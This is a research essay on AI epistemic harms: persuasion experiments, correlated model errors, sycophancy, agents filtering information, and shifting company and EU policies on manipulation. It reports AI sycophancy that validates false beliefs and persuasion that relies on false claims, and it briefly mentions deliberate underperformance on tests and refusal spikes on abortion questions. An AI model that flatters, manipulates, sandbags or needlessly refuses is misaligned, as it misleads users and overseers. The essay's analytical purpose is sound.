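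Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team that again included institute researchers, compared AI with ordinary people and skilled persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practice against the AI, didn't close the gap. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

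AI also changed what people did. It persuaded them to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group gave, while professional canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes experiments during the 2025 campaigns in Canada and Poland in which a chatbot shifted participants by about 10 points.

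Most of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The extra generosity had disappeared after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long chat, unlike most voters.

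The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to owning the problem of persuasion. This public body has the money and skill to measure the effect, and it publishes its findings, but it can't make a company retrain a model. Companies have also taken on part of the job. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, note that Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness and that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be free of political bias. These goals concern which side a model favors, so a model could meet them while arguing both sides of every question equally well with equally false claims.

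Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call it an open question "who, if anyone, ensures that what persuasive AI says is true". Listeners can't ensure this, because in these experiments the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with a listener's sense that the other side had lied. Developers could do it for their own models, but not for a small open model that a campaign has trained itself. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation was useful. Such a warning may give users some protection, but somebody would have to show it to them.

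### Could these conversations leave people better informed?

The same ability can correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, so someone who was 80% sure would typically end up about 64% sure. The effect lasted at least two months and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Few other methods of changing conspiracy beliefs have worked this well.

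Ordinary use may help too. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), British participants researched topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine, and learned about as much either way. MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study in which 67 people were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news while a chatbot was helping them. The fear that AI will harden political opinions may also be exaggerated. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which AI made political attitudes weaker but not stronger.

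Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that AI should be compared with what it replaces. Much human campaigning is selective or misleading. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

This is a serious argument, and it makes a general ban on persuasive AI look like a bad idea. But researchers in the conspiracy trial instructed the chatbot to argue against conspiracy theories, so the trial is good evidence of what a chatbot can do when someone directs it to argue for the truth. Ordinary chatbots are less reliable. Metaxa and Engler cite a late 2025 test in which ten leading models affirmed false news claims 35% of the time. They also cite research suggesting that people learn less deeply from AI summaries than from web search. Nobody has measured whether public knowledge has risen or fallen overall since hundreds of millions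 of people began using chatbots.

### When most advisers make the same mistakes

The hospital drug committee went wrong because all five members consulted the same assistant. Having each member use a different company's assistant would help only if the assistants made different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

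Results in forecasting are similar. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the outcomes of 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

If the errors of *n* advisers have a correlation of *r*, a standard formula shows that the average of their estimates is only as good as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.2, five advisers are worth 2.8 independent ones. With 0.77, they are worth 1.2, and adding more hardly helps. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones.

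Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the right answer. A majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

The correlation isn't always this high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies when they judged which of two answers was better. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models on its 62 tasks, had a correlation of 0.12, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. That is the opposite of the pattern Kim and colleagues found. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*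 (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that models released from 2024 to 2026 had mostly not become more alike. This is only mildly reassuring, because the 18 current models it compared tended to say similar things in different words, which could make the committee's advice look more independent than it was.

Researchers have shown that models share errors, but not yet that people have adopted those errors from the models. Spiro looked for this effect on Metaculus, a forecasting site, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out. People's forecasts moved toward what the models would have said, but apparently only because both were moving toward the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters who have little reason to copy a chatbot.

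The machine learning and AI ethics researchers who study monoculture are the best candidates to own this problem. They have a theory, good measures and public data on models, but they lack records of who consulted which assistant before a decision. No developer can fix the problem alone either, because the errors are correlated across several companies' products. A company would gain nothing by making its model wrong about different things, and making it more accurate might raise the correlation. A hospital can protect its own committee by having members write down their views before they consult an assistant, but nobody is in a position to do that for a whole profession.

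### Beliefs that change over months of use

AI companies have by far the most data on long-term use, and a few of their researchers have started to publish on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such conversations daily.

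Conversations most often went wrong through sycophantic validation, and the AI rarely made things up outright. Most of these conversations got worse as they went on. In around 50 instances, users appeared to adopt an elaborate false belief, and some acted on it by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most expressed no regret, which fits the earlier worry that people harmed in this way don't know it.

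Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though they couldn't determine why. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on thumbs-up ratings had helped make OpenAI's model sycophantic in April 2025.

Even this study couldn't have followed the parent in the vaccine case. For privacy reasons, the researchers analyzed one conversation at a time, so they would have seen six weeks of gradual change as a series of unrelated chats. They also saw only what users typed, which isn't always what users believe.

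Other researchers have studied long-term use without a company's help. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories donated by 52 people, about 140,000 prompts in all. Between 2023 and 2026, the participants increasingly treated AI as an authority on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. They were often unaware of this, and unhappy about it when they saw the analysis. Data donation lets researchers connect one person's conversations over several years, though 52 volunteers can't represent all users.

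Longer studies with more people have mostly been about well-being:

- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later.
- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, and the difference was still there two weeks after they started again.

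Either study could easily have included a short quiz on health and current affairs. Two weeks may be too short to undo a year of gradual change, but Zhao and colleagues' design could run for longer. The difficulty of long studies therefore explains only part of the gap. Researchers who can follow people for months seem to consider loneliness and dependence their subject, but not the accuracy of people's beliefs.

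The best argument that someone owns this harm is that companies now have teams working on it. These teams can access the data and talk to the people who train the model. Google DeepMind also runs its own trials. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. The researchers found that people came to feel closer to it mainly through repeated use, whether or not it was personalized. Requiring companies to switch off memory features might therefore not prevent the attachment.

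These teams come closer to owning the harm than any academic field does, but their employers decide what they study and publish. Metaxa and Engler think the history of social media shows that researchers can't rely on companies to provide data. Even a team that is very good at its job may answer to nobody outside the company.

### Agents that come between people and their sources

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to arrange home insurance. The agent reads 40 web pages, ignores 37 of them, bargains with an insurer's own agent, and comes back with one offer and a short explanation. Even if everything in the explanation is true and the customer checks every claim, they still won't know what the agent left out from the other 37 pages, or whether a better offer was available.

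Researchers have some evidence on a simpler version of this, in which a chatbot selects the news. *The News with ChatGPT* compared GPT-4o's news search with Google News, using over 80,000 political queries in eleven countries and 592,008 retrieved articles. GPT-4o's articles were less relevant and more controversial than those from Google News, but slightly less partisan. In an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India, those who used GPT-4o thought they had learned more but were worse at recognizing misinformation. This combination is bad because people who feel well informed have less reason to check what they read.

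Accurate summaries can also shift opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written summaries of historical events moved readers' political views, even though the summaries were accurate answers to neutral questions.

The larger harms are still predictions. In 2021, *Risks from AI persuasion* described how people who let one assistant filter their news might avoid other sources, for fear that a rival AI would manipulate them. Negotiation by AI agents is even less studied as an epistemic problem. If an agent settled too early and told its user the deal was the best available, the user would have a false belief about the market and would probably be satisfied.

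Researchers who audit search engines have the best claim to own this harm. They know how to send a system thousands of controlled queries and compare the results, and Metaxa and Engler want them to do it continuously. Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion. Refusals returned to normal a week later, so a single audit would almost certainly have missed the rise.

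Auditing works less well as agents become personal. An auditor can ask what anyone could ask, but can't reproduce an agent that has two years of notes about its user and access to their email. Many answers also vanish when the user closes the page, so nobody can go back and check them.

Responsibility is also divided. The developer trained the agent, another company may have supplied the search results, a website may have planted misleading text for agents to find, and the user chose to delegate. Each could blame the others with some justification. Google DeepMind's technical safety plan leaves out structural risks of this kind.

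### Officials and scientists who rely on AI advice

A mistaken belief matters more when the person who holds it makes decisions for others. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. An official who consults three models before a decision will probably feel more confident if the models agree. But if their errors were as correlated as the forecasting errors Spiro measured, the second and third opinions would add very little.

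Scientists can run into the same problem in a less obvious way. In Bayesian statistics, a researcher starts with a "prior", an estimate of how strong an effect is likely to be, and then updates it with data. The prior strongly influences the result when data is scarce, and some researchers now ask a language model to supply it. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) compared priors from one Anthropic model and two Google models with the correct values for 34 quantities in four datasets. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.96 to 0.99.

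If ten laboratories each ran a small study and took their priors from different models, their results would be biased in the same direction, and a later reviewer might count them as ten independent confirmations. The measured correlations somewhat exaggerate this danger, because part of the agreement came from a shared error that researchers could correct for once they knew about it. The models tended to estimate how a factor is related to the outcome on its own, when the analysis needed its effect with the other factors held constant.

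The case that this harm has an owner is stronger than for most, because somebody is accountable for the result. Ministers answer to parliaments, judges' rulings can be appealed, and scientists put their names on papers that others review and try to replicate. These checks are much older than AI and have caught many errors.

Review, replication and audits work best against one person's mistake. A reviewer who consults a similar model may find the same wrong prior reasonable, and a replication that uses that prior will repeat the error. Reviewers and auditors also need to know what advice someone received, which officials and scientists have little reason to record. The person responsible for a decision and everyone who checks it may therefore be unable to tell that it was wrong. Institutions could improve this with little effort by having people record their own estimate first, and then which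 model they asked and its output. Nobody seems to have shown yet that a specific policy or published finding was wrong because of a shared AI error.

### How far each harm is from having an owner

The answers to the four questions differ a good deal between the cases.

| Harm | Who can measure it? | Who has the data? | Who can change the system? | Who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Safety and HCI researchers | Anyone who can query the model | The developer | The developer, mainly to its users |
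| Conversational persuasion | UK AI Security Institute, universities | Experimenters; companies for real use | Developers, except for open models | Nobody clearly |
| Correlated answers | Machine learning researchers, for models only | Almost nobody, for groups of users | No developer alone | Nobody |
| Slow changes in belief | HCI researchers, with long studies | Companies; a few data donors | Developers | Nobody outside the company |
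| Agents as intermediaries | Auditors, for impersonal queries | Developers | Developers, search companies and websites, each in part | Nobody clearly |
| Officials' and scientists' reliance | Researchers, in tests with known answers | Rarely anyone | Developers and the institutions that use AI | The official or scientist |

The evidence that these harms occur is also uneven.

| Harm | Shown so far | Still a prediction |
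|---|---|---|
| Conversational persuasion | AI changes attitudes and donations in experiments, often with false claims | Lasting effects on elections or public opinion |
| Correlated answers | Models share many errors | Groups of people make worse decisions as a result |
| Slow changes in belief | Some users adopt false beliefs during conversations | Typical users' beliefs get less accurate over months |
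| Agents as intermediaries | AI news search can weaken people's ability to spot misinformation | Agents leave people with a false picture through what they omit |
| Officials' and scientists' reliance | Models give similar wrong advice on law and statistics | Wrong policies or findings follow |

Persuasion is the closest to having an owner. Researchers already have a test for it, which a developer could run before each release to report how persuasive the model was and how many of its claims were false. That would give persuasion the kind of measure that made sycophancy manageable, though it would do nothing about open models. Detecting slow changes in belief would require something like a panel of volunteers who donate their chats and take the same knowledge test every few months. The panel could also record which assistant each volunteer uses, providing some of the missing data on correlated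 answers.

Correlated answers would still be the hardest to fix, because even with a perfect measurement, every developer could say that it had made its own model as accurate as it could.

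## What happens when an institution drops or takes over a harm?

A division of labor between fields works only if each field keeps doing its part. Between 2024 and 2026, several institutions stopped working on false information or narrowed what they would study, while others took on manipulation by AI. Their decisions show whether anyone takes over the work when a field cuts back.

### The cuts to disinformation research

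The Stanford Internet Observatory, which opened in 2019, was one of the best-known disinformation research groups in the United States. During the 2020 election it helped lead the Election Integrity Partnership, whose researchers tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. The platforms labeled, removed or restricted 35% of the reported links, according to the partnership's own report, *The Long Fuse* (2021). Republicans in Congress later subpoenaed the observatory's records, and conservative activists sued it.

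In June 2024, the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the observatory. Stanford denied giving in to outside pressure. It said that the founding grants were running out, and that work on child safety and other online harms would continue. Either way, the election partnership ended. The University of Washington, one of its main partners, kept studying election rumors, so the overlap between the two groups partly protected the field.

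A larger withdrawal followed at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. On April 18, 2025, it announced new priorities and began ending grants that didn't fit them. NSF (2025) said it would not support anti-misinformation research that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans. It was following a January executive order in which President Trump accused the previous administration of censoring citizens under the guise of fighting misinformation.

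Most of the grants NSF ended were on subjects other than disinformation, especially diversity. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) counted about 430 in the first wave, worth $328 million. Nearly two dozen were on disinformation, election security and a few related subjects. Indicator, a publication about online deception, wrote to the researchers behind 136 grants that the decision might affect. It confirmed that at least 25 of these grants, worth $24.5 million, had ended with about $7.5 million unspent. Since only about a fifth of the researchers had replied, it guessed that the real loss was four or five times the unspent amount, or around $30 million.

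That guess was probably too high, because people who had just lost a grant had more reason to reply. Bainbridge (2025), in *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation*, later searched NSF's database and found 68 canceled grants whose abstracts mentioned misinformation or disinformation. If these had as much unspent money on average as Indicator's 25, the field lost about $20 million. These grants were a small part of what NSF cut, since its own list in May had 1,752 canceled grants. But NSF had awarded only 419 grants that mentioned either term in the decade to 2024, according to Indicator, and most of those had already finished.

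The courts have restored some of the money. In June 2025 a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate the University of California researchers' awards that it had ended by form letter, and NSF restored 114 awards at 45 institutions. The order protected researchers based on where they worked, regardless of what they studied. In August a federal judge in New York refused a similar request from 16 states. The Supreme Court, in a case about health research grants, then indicated that such disputes belong in a court that mainly awards money. Researchers who win there may not be paid until years later, after their teams have broken up.

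Other funders couldn't easily fill the gap because many of them were withdrawing at the same time. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) reported that the National Institutes of Health had ended at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, including some on how they undermine cancer treatment. The Pentagon cut its main social science program, and the FBI closed its unit tracking foreign influence operations. Facebook and Twitter, which had once supported this research, had also pulled back. Having several funders does little to protect a field if one change of government can remove most of them.

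### What the British institute and OpenAI set aside

Two of the most important AI safety organizations were narrowing their scope at a time when disinformation researchers might have hoped that such organizations would take over some disinformation research.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. When it set up the institute in 2023, the government had listed biased outputs, manipulation, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions among the harms to evaluate.

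The renaming affected the institute's work on persuasion less than the announcement suggested. Its researchers went on to publish the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 and 2026, so the institute kept studying the epistemic harm that looks most like a security threat. It more clearly dropped the study of unequal answers to different groups of users, the subject of much AI ethics research.

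OpenAI made a more specific change to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for before releasing a model. The first version, a beta from December 2023, covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. A model counted as "critical" on persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI could not release a model that scored even "high", the level below, unless safeguards brought the score down.

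In 2024, OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness partly by comparing their arguments with human replies from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. It reported that its o1 model argued better than roughly 80% to 90% of the people there. It rated the risk "medium", the highest rating that allowed release.

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. The second version tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

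1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. **Net new:** people couldn't have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or nothing feasible can undo it.

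OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criteria they fail. It probably isn't the second, measurability, since OpenAI had a test and outside researchers have since built better ones. The third, severity, and the fifth, which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, are more likely. Suppose chatbots persuaded enough parents to delay vaccination that measles returned. Measles kills about two in every 1,000 children who catch it, so it would take a million cases to cause 2,000 deaths. That would be deadly enough for the framework, but the harm could still fail the fifth criterion because the cases would build up over years, with several causes, and vaccination campaigns could reverse the trend.

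The framework says that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, and through limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. It would keep investigating influence operations and studying how models persuade and form relationships with users. OpenAI added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for showing where digital content came from. Google DeepMind's safety plan gave a similar reason for leaving out structural risks.

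These measures are useful, but none sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would have to delay a release. Fortune (2025) reported that some outside experts welcomed the framework's clearer categories while others criticized the removal of persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that part of the answer has to come from society but objected that OpenAI left persuasion off even its list of "Research Categories", abilities it studies because they might become dangerous later. This criticism seems fair, because the list exists for risks that don't yet meet the criteria and includes deliberately underperforming on tests, which doesn't directly harm anyone.

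Ten days after publishing its new framework, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The new framework leaves this problem out, but the old one's persuasion test would probably have missed it too, because it measured how well a model argues, not how readily it agrees.

OpenAI had not returned persuasion to its framework by September 2026. In August, after a security incident and early signs that a new model, Astra, had dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That document discussed monitoring, alignment and security, but not persuasion. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework. It is uncertain how much of the team behind the framework remains. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times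 reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI disputes this.

### Who took on manipulation

In July 2025, three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, the European Union included it in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists four risks that developers must always assess. One is "harmful manipulation", defined as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized messages. The definition emphasizes long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence.

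The code requires each developer to define its own levels of risk, state which it considers acceptable, and test its model against them. It doesn't specify how many people a model may mislead, or by how much. Developers can use benchmarks, simulations or studies with human participants, and normally have to let outside evaluators test the model too. Joining the code is voluntary, but companies that don't join still have to show that they comply with the law, which provides for fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

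OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the code. Within four months of removing persuasion from its own framework, OpenAI had agreed to assess something very similar for European regulators. The two decisions are technically compatible, since the code covers risks to democracy and basic rights that OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out. But whether persuasion counts as a major risk of a model evidently depends a good deal on who writes the definition.

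In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could cause severe harm by misusing it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The company treats this as misuse, which presupposes a person who wants to manipulate others.

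*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind researchers, shows how a company might measure this. The researchers had 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India talk with a model about public policy, finance or health. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how much it changed what people believed and did (its efficacy). Propensity didn't reliably predict efficacy. A developer that only counts manipulative sentences in a model's replies may therefore misjudge their effect, and has to run studies with people to measure it. Safety researchers have rarely run such studies, so a threshold that requires them could bring safety research closer to HCI.

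Anthropic gave a third answer. Its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy recognized that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said that researchers didn't yet understand this capability well enough to make commitments about it. The company deals with manipulation mainly in training. Its January 2026 constitution tells its Claude models not to manipulate people and to protect users' ability to reason for themselves. These instructions cover ordinary conversations better than a threshold for severe harm does, but outsiders can't easily tell when a company has failed to follow them.

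| Document | What it covers | What happens if a model does badly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Persuasive ability | No release at "high" or above, after safeguards |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | No commitment on persuasion | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion handled elsewhere | No threshold |
| EU code, July 2025 | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior on a large scale | Developer must reduce the risk to a level it has defined as acceptable |
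| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Misuse of a model to change beliefs in high-stakes situations | Company reviews safeguards before release |

### Did anyone pick up what disinformation research lost?

The dates suggest that nobody was trying to replace the American research. The first draft of the EU's code listed persuasion and manipulation in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. Google DeepMind researchers had been testing models for persuasion since at least early 2024. Neither institution gave the loss of disinformation research as a reason for its work.

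The subjects don't match well either. The projects that lost grants included a study of how repeating a lie makes people believe it, research on how to get social media users to verify their sources, audits of fact-checkers for bias, and the development of lessons about AI. The psychologist Lisa Fazio's work on repetition would be useful to anyone studying the parent in the vaccine case, who heard the same doubts for six weeks, but no manipulation threshold requires a company to find out how repetition works.

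Technology for tracing content is the main exception. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology lost a grant for a tool to detect AI-made videos and photos, and Indicator found at least two canceled projects on authenticating images or videos. Companies are also working on this. OpenAI (2026) included deepfakes and content provenance in its policy agenda, although it listed them with education and jobs under "AI resilience" and gave safety a separate heading. Companies have good commercial reasons to label their own images, but less reason to study why people believe unlabeled ones.

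Safety bodies and disinformation researchers also look for different sizes of effect. Suppose an assistant makes its users slightly worse informed about health, so that they answer 78% of basic questions correctly instead of 80%. Across 100 million users and 20 questions, that is 40 million additional wrong beliefs. No one intended them and no single conversation did much damage, so the harm would fall outside Google DeepMind's threshold and probably outside the EU's "strategic distortion". The EU code requires companies to look for other large-scale risks to health or society, so a company could decide to include this one, but detecting it would take a study that none of these documents calls for.

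The new thresholds still have some value. Before 2023, no major developer had published a level of persuasiveness that could delay a release, and a law now backs one version of the idea. A company that runs careful experiments on deliberate manipulation will also learn something about accidental influence. But the research the United States stopped funding was mostly about how people come to believe false things, while the work the safety bodies took on is mostly about how dangerous a model could be if misused.

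### Whom do experts and courts hold responsible?

Saeri and colleagues also asked their 272 experts who should deal with each AI risk. Three of the risks involve misinformation: false information that AI produces by accident, a loss of shared reality as people see only what suits their beliefs, and deliberate disinformation and surveillance. The experts rated each type of organization from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

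For nearly all the risks, developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) each got a median rating of 4 or 5. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, which the expert considered the best place to intervene against misinformation even though individuals share it.

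A few experts wanted to move responsibility to deployers, the companies that build AI into a product. One argued, about the loss of shared reality, that deployers choose the default settings, rank what people see and profit from their attention. Another pointed out that firms such as OpenAI and Google are both developers and deployers, and can do more about this harm as deployers, for example by limiting access for vulnerable people. This makes sense for the vaccine chatbot, because its memory feature was a product decision, and a developer could improve the model without looking at what the feature did over six weeks.

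Saeri and colleagues warn that when many groups share responsibility, none of them may take it. Their two main candidates for responsibility can also fail together, because competition discourages developers from being careful and gives them a reason to lobby for weaker rules. The ratings are hard to act on because a single question combined who could address a risk, who ought to, and who causes it. Only nine of the experts said they worked at a leading AI company, so the answers mostly reflect what people outside those companies think developers should do.

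American courts may give a more binding answer. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

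Encouraging a delusion is plainly an epistemic harm, and these suits are the most direct attempt so far to hold a developer legally responsible for one. Because a state can sue on the public's behalf, the suits don't depend on victims noticing that anything is wrong. If the cases go ahead, the states may also obtain internal records that researchers have never seen.

Courts are less suited to the slower harms. A death or a psychotic episode has a date and a chat log, so a judge can ask what the company knew and what it should have done. Nobody could produce similar evidence that ChatGPT had made a particular person a bit worse at checking sources. Lawsuits might also make the slower harms harder to study, because a company that measures how its product affects people's beliefs creates documents that plaintiffs could use against it. A law requiring every developer to make such measurements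 would remove that disadvantage for the companies that do the most research.

### Should governments and companies judge what is true?

Some people think many of these withdrawals were right. They argue that a government that decides which claims are misinformation will eventually use that power against its critics. It wouldn't need to ban anything, because it could pay researchers to identify false claims, and platforms that fear regulation would remove them. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressured Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, and that he regretted not objecting more openly.

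Authorities also make mistakes. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped in May, when scientists and the US government were again taking the possibility of a laboratory leak seriously. In March, Facebook could have removed a post arguing for that possibility under a rule meant to protect the truth. If several platforms rely on the same experts, such an error will also be hard to correct, because the people who might have noticed it can't make themselves heard.

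The objection has some force against the Election Integrity Partnership, which reported posts to platforms, but it is much weaker against the NSF grants. Myers found no evidence that any of the canceled studies had led to censorship, and none of the abstracts that The New York Times reviewed called for it. One canceled project looked for ways around censorship in China. Indicator also notes that research by NSF-funded misinformation scholars helped shape Community Notes, X's system for letting users add context to posts, which may have reduced the number of posts that platforms remove. The NSF awarded 174 of these grants under the first Trump administration, compared with 207 under Biden.

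A study can be useful to a censor without calling for censorship, as defenders of the cuts could point out. A tool that finds false claims about vaccines will also find claims an official merely dislikes. But research on computer security or opinion polling is equally open to misuse, and a government that wanted to prevent misuse could restrict what agencies do with the results. Ending the research also prevents people from learning whether fact-checkers are biased, which critics of censorship have good reason to want to know.

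Staying out of a dispute is much harder for a chatbot developer than for a social media company, which can leave a post about vaccines alone and let users argue about it. When a user asks a chatbot about vaccines, it has to say something, and its developer has influenced the answer through the training data and post-training, whether or not anyone at the company thought about vaccines. Declining to answer is also a choice, and it leaves the user with whatever they read first.

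In July 2025, the American government's AI Action Plan recommended deleting references to misinformation from the main federal guide to managing AI risks. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Deciding whether a model meets that standard requires someone to judge what is true.

Concentrated power is still a concern, and it may be a greater one for AI than it was for social media. If one developer trains a model to defend the official position on every medical question, hundreds of millions of people will hear the same view, even when it is wrong. A safer approach is to set rules for how a model influences people and avoid dictating its conclusions wherever possible. A regulator could require a company to report how often its model abandons an answer when a user pushes back without new evidence, or how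 the model's persuasiveness changes when it is allowed to make false claims. Someone would still have to check the facts in these tests, but the tests could use questions with well-established answers, and outsiders could publish their own versions with different questions.
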